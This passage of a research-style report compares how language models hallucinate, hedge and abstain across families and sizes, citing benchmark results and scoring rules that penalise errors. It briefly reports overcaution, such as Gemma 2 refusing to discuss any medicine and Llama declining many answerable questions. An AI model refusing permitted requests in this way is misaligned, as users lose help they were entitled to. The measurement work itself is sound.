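Suppose the two graders agree on 90 of 100 replies, and each marks 30 as right, 50 as wrong and 20 as abstained. Chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.38, so kappa is 0.52 / 0.62, or about 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The ten disagreements are worth reading closely, because many will reveal a gap in the rules. The graders can then fix the rules, grade a new sample and settle any remaining disagreements with a third person.

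A language model can grade the remaining replies if it matches the agreed grades closely enough. Moon's judge, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, matched the audited grades for 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, with a kappa of 0.95. The second rater in that audit was a Claude model, so these figures are somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among people would be.

A simple program that compared answers with a list and looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence did worse, matching only 83.8% of the audited grades. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every reply that the judge counted as an abstention lacked such a phrase in its first sentence, so a tester who relied on the program would have concluded that these models almost never abstain.

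The choice of judge matters too. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives. The version of AbstentionBench in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, uses Llama 3.1 8B as the judge by default. Someone comparing small Llama models with others should probably use a different judge, in case a model grades replies that resemble its own more leniently.

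As precautions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* has its judge grade every reply three times and allows a verdict of "unknown" when the judge can't determine whether a reply matches the reference. In a food test, someone who knows the dish could review the replies marked "unknown". The judge also needs a separate prompt for invented dishes, because there is no right answer to compare the replies with.

### Scores that deduct points for errors

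Accuracy rewards guessing, while the conditional hallucination rate rewards a model for declining everything. A single score can balance the two by deducting points for errors. AA-Omniscience's main score, the Omniscience Index, is:

index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly right answers add nothing, and the index runs from −100 to 100.

A model that always abstains scores 0. When Jackson and colleagues published the test, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each error. Models that answer often would then score higher, but a model that always abstained would still score 0.

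Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model. But a useless model and one that gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers can both score 0, so accuracy should appear beside the score.

The size of the deduction determines how confident a model should be before it answers. OpenAI's research paper proposed choosing a confidence threshold t first, then deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

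p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering pays if this is greater than 0, which means:

p > (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. So a model scores highest on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

The Omniscience Index deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A deduction of 3 corresponds to 75% and a deduction of 9 to 90%. (The OpenAI paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a misprint.) A high threshold would suit questions about allergens, while a low one might be enough for dinner ideas.

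Some papers put the same rule on another scale. Kalai and colleagues give t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected score of answering is p − t. At any one threshold, all of these scales rank models in the same order, but scores from different scales aren't directly comparable.

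Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the rule so that a model can adjust to it, as students do in an exam. Small models don't seem to adjust much. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have raised the average abstention rate of Moon's 12 checkpoints or left it unchanged, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. One checkpoint treated 40% of the questions inconsistently, for example by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one.

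For small models, applying the deduction afterwards to replies from the neutral prompt is therefore more informative. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for systems that answer from supplied documents. It deducts 4 points for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%, and does not tell the systems about the rule, so the result measures their default behaviour. A tester who states the rule should try at least two thresholds, because a high abstention rate at only one could come entirely from the wording.

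### An example with two models

Suppose two small models take the 200-question test with the neutral prompt. Each gets 48 of the 160 real dishes right. Model A is wrong on 104 and abstains on 8, while model B is wrong on 40 and abstains on 72. Of the 40 invented dishes, A accepts 30 and B accepts 6. On the real dishes, A hedges 6 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and B hedges 6 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

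| Rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48 / 160 = 30% | 48 / 160 = 30% |
| Abstention rate | 8 / 160 = 5% | 72 / 160 = 45% |
| Error rate | 104 / 160 = 65% | 40 / 160 = 25% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 104 / 112 = 93% | 40 / 112 = 36% |
| Right answers among those attempted | 48 / 152 = 32% | 48 / 88 = 55% |
| Hedging rate | 18 / 152 = 12% | 22 / 88 = 25% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (48 − 104) / 160 = −35 | 100 × (48 − 40) / 160 = +5 |
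| False acceptance rate | 30 / 40 = 75% | 6 / 40 = 15% |

A and B would tie on a leaderboard based on accuracy, although A gives more than twice as many false answers. Answering fewer questions explains only part of B's advantage. If A declined questions at random until it attempted only 88, it would get about 28 right and 60 wrong, compared with 48 right and 40 wrong for B.

Model A hedges about 12% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, so a user can't use its hedges to tell which answers to doubt. Model B hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 13% of its right ones, so its hedges are a useful warning, though 60% of its wrong answers still come without one.

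B's positive index depends on the size of the deduction for errors. At any threshold t, a model scores above 0 only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds t. B therefore scores above 0 at thresholds up to 55%, and A at thresholds up to 32%. At 75%, where each error loses 3 points, A averages −1.65 points per question and B −0.45, so a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

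The invented dishes should stay out of the index, because the scores would otherwise depend on how many of them the tester included. If each acceptance counted as an error and each rejection as an abstention, A would fall to −43 and B to +1.

With only 112 missed questions, B's conditional rate is uncertain. An approximate 95% interval is:

0.357 ± 1.96 × √(0.357 × 0.643 / 112) = 0.357 ± 0.089

This gives a range of about 27% to 45%. The formula is less reliable for small counts and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, works better in those cases. It gives 87% to 96% for A's conditional rate, so the difference between the models is far too large to be chance. It gives 7% to 29% for B's false acceptance rate, which comes from only 40 dishes.

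These intervals don't account for grading mistakes. A judge with a 3% error rate would misgrade about five of the 160 replies. If all five were abstentions that the judge marked as wrong, B's true error count would be 35, and its conditional rate would be 31% instead of 36%.

To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, the tester would need about 350 missed questions, which at this accuracy means about 500 real dishes. Asking the same 160 questions several times would average out variation in the model's replies, but the results would still depend on the same 160 dishes.

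## How hedging and abstention differ between model families

Two real models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, differ in much the same way as the made-up models A and B. *KGHaluBench* compares 25 models, including these two, on randomly chosen Wikidata subjects such as people, businesses and paintings. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. The instructions tell the model to say that it can't answer if it doesn't know the subject well enough.

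A small language model picks out the abstentions. A program then compares the meaning and wording of each remaining reply with the subject's Wikipedia description, and counts the reply as a hallucination if the two aren't similar enough. Each model answered 1,500 questions. The conditional rate in the last row is calculated from the other rows.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Reply matched the subject | 38.80% | 38.80% |
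| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 49% | 96% |

Llama and Gemma could describe the same share of subjects. When they couldn't describe one, Llama made something up about half the time and Gemma nearly every time.

A match only means the reply is about the right subject. For both models, about half of the requested facts in the matching replies were wrong or missing. Llama still has a much higher accuracy score on the benchmark, 29% against 20%, because an abstention earns one of the three points available for each question. Without that credit, both models would score about 18–19%.

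The matching agreed with human judges on only 78–79% of replies, depending on the cut-off. The program also picks new subjects for each run, so the two models were probably tested on different subjects. The exact tie at 38.80% is therefore partly luck, but neither problem would explain why Llama abstained twelve times as often as the other model.

### Asking about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, compared models on a much larger scale by asking only about invented things. They made up 62,411 of these, comprising 36,901 terms and 25,510 named entities such as events and festivals. To invent a term, they replaced half the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". To invent an entity, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as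 in the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

They then searched 2.3 trillion tokens of text for each name, in four styles of capitalisation, and discarded any name that appeared. Two people rated a sample and found the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. The invented entities were also about as plausible, but less specific.

A phrase that is missing from a collection can still make sense, as the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" does. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model can sensibly explain the term as a skin reaction to the drug. Under the grading, that reply counts as a hallucination unless it includes enough caution. Some of the measured acceptance of invented terms is therefore harmless, though this affects all the models.

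Jung and Gonen asked six widely used models four kinds of question about every name. The table gives false acceptance rates, averaged with equal weight across 17 categories of names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% | 10.3% |
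| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 73.3% |

Every model accepted more invented names when the question assumed they existed. Gemma 3 12B denied or doubted about half of the names when asked whether they existed, but explained 87% of them when asked what they meant.

Llama is an exception on dates and places, accepting fewer inventions when asked about them than when asked about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date or place allows fewer plausible answers than a question about meaning. Questions about a term's uses or the origin of its name are also open-ended, and they produced more inventions than questions about dates and places.

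In a food test, asking whether an invented dumpling exists would therefore probably give a lower false acceptance rate than asking what goes into it. The second question is closer to what a user would type.

An abstention can also contain a hallucination. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there was no well-documented event of that name, but then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found false claims about related things in 11 (17%). A grader who stops reading at "I'm not aware of this dish" could miss an invented recipe later in the answer.

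### Reasoning models and specialised models

Reasoning models did worse on most of these questions, but the comparison with other models is not controlled, because the models come from different developers and differ in much more than reasoning. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 4% of a sample of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 55% when asked what they meant.

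More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B. At the medium setting, it accepted 41% of the terms when asked what they meant. Jung and Gonen counted only finished replies, and about a fifth of the replies to these questions ran past the length limit. Even if all of those had accepted the term, the rate would be about 53%, slightly below the rate at the low setting. For questions about places, only a quarter of the replies finished, so the apparent fall from 73% to 44% is weak evidence of improvement.

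Within Qwen 3, the rates mostly fell as model size increased to 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 billion, so larger models were not reliably safer.

Someone with questions about a specialised domain might choose a model trained for it. Jung and Gonen compared three such models with general ones, using invented terms from the relevant field:

| Field | General model | Specialised model |
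|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B v0.1: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B v0.1: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

Only MedGemma improved on its general counterpart, and it still accepted nearly half of the terms. The increases for BioMistral and SaulLM are what we would expect from Becker and colleagues' experiment if the specialised training texts contained many facts that the base model didn't know. But Jung and Gonen didn't examine the training data, and this explanation doesn't account for MedGemma's improvement.

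### What caution costs

Jung and Gonen asked the same kinds of question about well-known real concepts, which appear at least 500 times in their text collection. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which accepted the fewest invented concepts, also tended to decline these questions more often than the other models did. Part of their good record therefore comes from declining more questions in general.

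Some of those refusals were reasonable, because a question such as "Where was X discovered?" doesn't suit every real term. For common concepts, many of the replies counted as abstentions treated the concept as real but said it had no particular date or place.

*HalluLens* (2025) measures the drawback using 5,000 short questions, which a language model wrote from Wikipedia pages ranging from obscure to famous. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

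| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9% | 18.5% | 58.6% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.9% | 12.7% | 73.4% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 17.3% | 74.9% | 91% |

Llama gave about one-ninth as many wrong answers as Mistral and half as many right ones. It doesn't seem to have declined questions at random, since about 52% of its answers were right, compared with 24% for Gemma and 19% for Mistral. It's unclear whether Llama could have correctly answered many of the questions it declined, because the researchers didn't ask them again with an instruction to guess.

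The length of the requested reply also matters. Llama declined only 23% of prompts that called for at least a paragraph, and none of the other three models declined more than 4%. These prompts left out the most obscure half of the pages, so easier subjects probably account for some of the drop. It may also be harder for a model to abstain when the prompt asks for an essay.

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those on rare concepts and 0.32 with those on common ones. This supports using invented dishes to predict how a model will treat rare ones. But a correlation of 0.76 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained, so invented dishes can't replace rare real ones in a test.

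### Hedges that nobody asked for

These rates don't measure how often a wrong answer comes with a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) counted the hedges that five open models added without being asked. They asked each model 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the subject removed. For example, one question asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the incomplete version asked only about "this chief".

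Over both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 82.5% |

Each figure comes from roughly 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error is 7 to 10 points. The bottom three models are too close to rank, but Gemma 4 seems to hedge more than they do.

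Hedging was a weak sign of error. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. The AUROC for predicting errors from the wording was 0.56, close to chance, because most answers, right or wrong, were worded with about the same confidence.

The incomplete questions tested whether models warn the user when they have to guess. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases, with little variation between models (31.7–35.9%). When they answered anyway, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the full questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers and 22.3% of the wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers noted the missing context or said which subject the model had assumed.

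These figures need several qualifications:

- All five models have at least 27 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how often small models hedge.
- The prompt told models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedging.
- The coding put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements. A broader definition of a hedge would bring the 75.3% down.

Sadi and colleagues also found that models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones. The gap was at least 21 points for every model, but it is poor evidence about rare knowledge because 34 of the 64 specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. A model can fail those because it has read the false answer many times. Another 14 questions across the whole test referred to answer options that the prompt didn't include. Without them, the error rates were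 54.5% and 28.6%, so these questions didn't cause the gap.

Both raters marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, a mistake any tester could make. They agreed closely on which answers were right, with a kappa of 0.85, but kappa can't detect an error they share. The researchers later relabelled 247 of the 1,420 factual replies as abstentions, using an AI system to help find them. Reading a few dozen replies under each label before calculating any rates would probably have caught the mistake.

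### Whether the rankings hold

Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters appear in both of the tests that use invented things. The table shows how they compare.

| Model | Declined real questions, *HalluLens* | Accepted inventions, *HalluLens* | Accepted inventions, Jung and Gonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 49% | 9% |
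| Mistral 7B | 8% | 86% | 34% |

Llama is the most cautious and Mistral is the least cautious in every column. Llama models did the grading in *HalluLens* and identified the abstentions in *KGHaluBench*, which might have favoured Llama 3.1 8B. But Jung and Gonen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge, and Llama was still the most cautious.

Gemma 2 did better than Qwen 2.5 in *HalluLens* but worse in Jung and Gonen's test. Gemma 2's rate in *HalluLens* is misleadingly low because the model refused to discuss any medicines, real or invented. Medicines made up a quarter of one of the two sets of invented names. If Gemma 2 accepted none of them, it must have accepted about 78% of the rest of that set. Without medicines, its average across the two sets would then be about 50%, roughly level with Qwen 2.5, although Qwen 2.5's figure would change too. This might explain Gemma 2's lead in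 *HalluLens*, but not why Qwen 2.5 did so much better in Jung and Gonen's test.

A model can also seem cautious in one test and overconfident in another. GPT-OSS 20B abstained on 56% of the *KGHaluBench* questions, more than any other model there, yet when asked what Jung and Gonen's invented terms meant, it explained 41–55% of them. Much of the difference may come from the prompts, since only those in *KGHaluBench* include an instruction to say when the model can't answer.

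Llama 3.2 3B shows an even sharper contrast between tests. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 784 questions, most of them about events after the models' supposed training cutoffs. Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly. In the medical test of *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the same model got no more than half of the questions right but abstained on at most 2.4%. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 1–9% in that test and Gemma 3 4B on 1–4%, so the gap between Meta's and Google's models almost disappeared.

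Rankings also change between generations. Gemma 2 9B accepted 16.5% of Jung and Gonen's inventions, while Gemma 3 12B accepted 73.3%. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 9-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 2 had false acceptance rates of 40% and 41% in *HalluLens*. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of ten models, Gemma 3 4B also answered more unanswerable questions than any other. Gemma 4 hedges more often, which may mean that this trend has reversed.

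Meta's models became less cautious in at least one case. Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 52% of the short questions in *HalluLens*, while Llama 3.3 70B declined 20%. Qwen hardly changed between versions 2.5 and 3 in Jung and Gonen's test.

OpenAI's models changed the most. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-4.1 mini abstained on 0.4% of questions and GPT-5 mini on 49.7%. The conditional hallucination rate, calculated from the published figures, fell from 98% to 7%. The share of subjects described correctly also fell, from 78% to 46%, so GPT-5 mini probably abstained on many subjects it could have described.

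Even models that one developer offers at around the same time can abstain at different rates. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test of Arctic science, abstention rates on questions whose options included a correct answer ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, both OpenAI models. A claim that "Llama is cautious" or "Gemma is overconfident" therefore needs to specify the model version, and preferably the prompt.

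A model's ability to choose which questions to decline may be more stable than the number it declines. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) measures this ability by the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. It reports consistent rankings across 16 models and five sets of questions, regardless of how often each model refuses. If that holds up, a tester could use a prompt to make a model decline more or fewer questions, but would need a different model to get better choices about which ones to decline.

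### What could explain the differences

Training for abstention is the best-supported explanation for the differences between families. According to Kazei, Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included identifying questions the model answered confidently but wrongly and training it to refuse them. This fits Llama 3.1 8B's top ranking. In older tests, *HALoGEN* also found that Llama models refused more of the questions they should refuse than Mistral and OLMo models did, and suggested post-training as a possible reason.

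Kazei reports no equivalent step in the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma. This is only weak evidence that the step was absent, because developers leave a lot out of these accounts. Meta's step also can't be a complete remedy, because Llama 3 8B described most African dishes without any of the hedging phrases that Magomere and colleagues searched for, and Llama 3.3 70B declined far fewer questions than the version before it.

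The kind of question a model learns to decline may matter as much as how many it declines. Qwen3 1.7B declined 147 of Kazei's questions, all about the period after its supposed cut-off. Nearly every question about that period mentions a year, and the refusals almost always began by mentioning the model's knowledge cut-off. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Academy Award for best actor in 1968, it confidently named the wrong man. A model like this would probably not abstain on a question about a nettle dumpling, because nothing in the question suggests a recent event.

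Kazei also tested whether Qwen could correctly answer questions it had refused. Just before the model began its reply, Kazei shifted the model's internal activity away from the pattern that precedes a refusal. At the strongest setting, Qwen gave wrong answers to 23 of 30 questions it had previously refused, so its refusals on these questions had mostly replaced errors.

Llama 3.2 3B's results look very different in the same experiment, but the comparison is imperfect because the models differed greatly in what they knew. All three models got 30–32% of the questions right overall, but Llama got only one of the 488 later questions right, so it must have answered about 80% of the earlier ones correctly. Qwen got 47% of the earlier questions and 19% of the later ones right, and it may have seen some of the later facts in training.

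Rewards for abstaining could have similar effects to training on refusals. They might explain why OLMo 3 7B declined more biographies after its later stages of post-training, or why GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini differ. Neither comparison separates any effect of these rewards from the effects of other changes in training.

Some refusals come from safety training rather than missing knowledge. Gemma 2 refused to discuss any medicine, which lowered its false acceptance rate, but it would have refused a question about aspirin too. Questions about cuisine should mostly avoid this problem, except those about foraged plants, raw meat or home preserving. A tester can check for it by asking about famous foods of the same kind. If a model declines to name the mushrooms in a well-known dish, its refusal to name those in an obscure one isn't evidence that it can detect gaps in its knowledge.

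Comparing finished models can't separate the effects of data, rewards and safety rules, because each developer changes all three together. A better experiment would give different post-training to copies of one base model, such as the pretrained Gemma 3 4B. One copy could be trained to refuse questions it gets wrong, another to refuse the same number of randomly chosen questions, and a third could get no refusal training. If only the first declined questions about obscure dishes while still answering questions about famous ones, the choice of which questions to refuse in training would explain the difference.

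## What changes with model size

Models in the same family usually share a developer and most of their training recipe. Comparing their sizes therefore gives a rough idea of what extra parameters do, though a developer may post-train its small models differently. Accuracy nearly always rises with size, but the share of questions a model declines changes much less predictably.

### Three sizes of GPT-5

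OpenAI ran three reasoning models from the GPT-5 family on SimpleQA without web access. It doesn't publish their parameter counts, but mini is smaller than the full model and nano is smaller still. The last three rows of the table can be derived from the first two.

| | gpt-5-thinking-nano | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11% | 22% | 55% |
| Wrong | 31% | 26% | 40% |
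| Declined | 58% | 52% | 5% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 35% | 33% | 89% |
| Wrong answers among those attempted | 74% | 54% | 42% |

Mini gives the fewest false answers overall, but an answer is most likely to be right if it comes from the full model, because 42% of that model's answers are wrong, compared with 74% of nano's. Nano's conditional rate is almost as good as mini's, but nano is right only half as often.

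A simple formula connects these rates:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

A model's error rate is the share of questions it misses multiplied by the share of those misses where it gives a false answer. This is 0.45 × 0.89 = 0.40 for the full model and 0.78 × 0.33 = 0.26 for mini. Because the full model misses far fewer questions, it could give a false answer to 58% of them and still make no more errors than mini.

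If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, mini is not the best option on these questions for any value of k, despite its low conditional rate. The full model scores higher than mini until k reaches about 2.4. Above that, mini scores higher than the full model, but both average well below zero, so a model that declined every question would beat them.

### When the model chooses what to claim

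OpenAI also tested the family on prompts that call for long answers, using LongFact for details about broad concepts or specific objects and FActScore for biographies of notable people. OpenAI used its o3 model to list the claims in each answer and check them with a search tool. The table gives the share of claims with errors, obtained by matching the bars in OpenAI's charts to their legends.

| | Nano | Mini | Full model |
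|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| LongFact, objects | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| FActScore, biographies | 7.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| FActScore, with web search | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The smallest model does look worse on biographies, where its share of errors is about twice as high. That ratio stays the same when OpenAI lets all three models search the web.

Mini matched the full model on biographies but got fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions right. One likely reason is that a model writing a biography can choose which facts to include. If it doesn't know where a physicist went to school, it can write about her prize instead. Each SimpleQA question requires one particular fact. The people in FActScore are also well known, so mini's 3.7% error rate is weak evidence of how accurately it would describe something obscure, such as a dumpling from one valley.

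The claim-level rate also does not adjust for how much a model writes. A cautious five-sentence biography can score better than a full-page one, and a refusal contributes no claims.

### Larger models in other families

*HalluLens* allows size comparisons in five more families. The arrows point from the smaller model to the larger. The first three columns of figures come from its short questions about Wikipedia pages, and the last gives the false acceptance rate averaged over its two sets of invented names.

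| Family | Right | Declined | Conditional hallucination rate | Accepted inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B → 70B → 405B) | 9% → 30% → 32% | 83% → 52% → 57% | 9% → 26% → 17% | 13% → 24% → 7% |
| Claude 3 (Haiku → Sonnet) | 18% → 19% | 64% → 57% | 23% → 30% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemma 2 (9B → 27B) | 19% → 26% | 23% → 19% | 72% → 74% | 40% → 41% |
| Mistral (7B → Nemo 12B) | 17% → 24% | 8% → 1% | 91% → 99% | 86% → 83% |
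| Qwen 2.5 (7B → 14B) | 13% → 18% | 14% → 16% | 84% → 80% | 49% → 30% |

Accuracy rose in all six steps, though Claude's gain is small enough that it could be partly chance. The conditional rate rose in four steps and fell in two. False acceptance fell in a different set of four steps and rose in the other two.

On one of the two sets, made up of invented species and medicines, acceptance of the names did not fall steadily with model size. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 20% of them, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 41%, and Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11%. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 67%, so comparing only that model with Llama 3.1 405B would make it look as if increasing size solves the problem. The two 70B models differ by 26 points, nearly as much as the 29-point gap between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1.

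Even the direction of the effect can depend on the test, as it does for two open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports their results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which tests publicly available facts about people.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 20B | 7% | 91% | 2% | 98% |
| SimpleQA, 120B | 17% | 78% | 5% | 94% |
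| PersonQA, 20B | 16% | 53% | 31% | 63% |
| PersonQA, 120B | 30% | 49% | 21% | 70% |

OpenAI says the 20B and 120B open models were expected to do worse than o4-mini because smaller models know less and "tend to hallucinate more". The 20B model's error rate fits that pattern, as it is higher than the 120B model's on both tests. On PersonQA, however, the 20B model was less likely than the 120B model to make something up when it lacked the right answer. Both PersonQA results describe the same replies, so reporting only one would mislead readers.

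The effect of model size is no more consistent in more recent small models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which included Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, the larger model answered fewer unanswerable questions in four of five families. In three of those four, it also declined to answer more of the answerable questions.

### AA-Omniscience in 2025 and 2026

Results on the expert-level questions of AA-Omniscience were similar at its launch in November 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% conditional rate, which works out to about −6 on the Omniscience Index. GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% conditional rate, which works out to about −10. GPT-5's higher conditional rate slightly more than offset its higher accuracy.

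The models in that comparison differ in developer as well as size. Claude 4.1 Opus, a much larger model from Anthropic, got 36% of the questions right and had an index of 4.8, so it was wrong on about 31% of them, or 49% of those it didn't get right. Within Anthropic's range, too, the larger model answered more questions correctly and, on the rest, more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, though Haiku belongs to a later generation.

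Jackson and colleagues found that general intelligence, measured by a separate index of ten tests, did not reliably predict knowledge or a low conditional rate. Llama 3.1 405B did better on the Omniscience Index than several models that beat it on general tasks. Size may still matter for accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, suggested that Grok 4 came first on accuracy because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. This is a guess about one model, but it fits Li's finding that accuracy on obscure facts rises steadily with parameter count.

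Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. That puts its conditional rate at over 80%. At the end of 2025, one could reasonably have concluded that the most knowledgeable models don't decline to answer.

The 2026 results no longer support that. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it is wrong on about 22% of the questions and has a conditional rate of 69%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher index, 54, and a much lower conditional rate, 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and less than 5% wrong.

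Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional rate, 4%. It isn't among the top three models on the index, so its score there is at most 46. It must therefore get fewer than half of the questions right and decline most of the others. Evidently, a leading model can be as reluctant to guess as any small one. Training on the published questions doesn't seem to explain these results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

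### Where smaller models do worse

The evidence that small models hallucinate more is stronger for long answers. The broadest study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), tested 11 open models in 30 languages with 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles.

Nobody could check that many answers by hand, so they trained a detector. It reads each answer beside the relevant article and marks the tokens that look hallucinated. The detector makes mistakes of its own, and the researchers corrected for them:

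hallucination rate = (precision × tokens marked) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks. Suppose the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. Then 600 of the marked tokens are hallucinated. Since those 600 are 75% of all hallucinated tokens, the true total is 800, or 8% of the 10,000.

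Average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12% of tokens. Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more than models with 7 to 9 billion (p = 0.01), but the pattern varied by model family. The smaller models hallucinated more in the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model hallucinated more in Gemma 2, and the EuroLLM models did not differ significantly.

The p-value makes the result look more general than it is. Ul Islam and colleagues had 15 estimates for each model, from three versions of the detector and five sets of answers, but these are repeated measurements of the same few models. They support the claim that these particular small models did worse, but they are much weaker evidence about small models in general, because the study compared only four families and one of them showed the opposite result.

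The gap between the size groups also widened as models supported more languages. A small model may have to spread its limited storage over all of them, but this explanation predicts the largest gap for EuroLLM, which supports 35 languages and showed no significant gap.

None of this measures how readily the models abstain, because a reply of "I don't know" adds only a few harmless tokens to the total and hardly affects the rate. Both size groups also count as small by this report's definition, so the study can't show what happens above 9 billion parameters.

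*HalluHard* (2026) tests larger models in conversations of several turns, in four areas that require specialised knowledge. The table gives their hallucination rates without web search.

| | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 93% | 93% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 91% | 93% | 50% | 72% |
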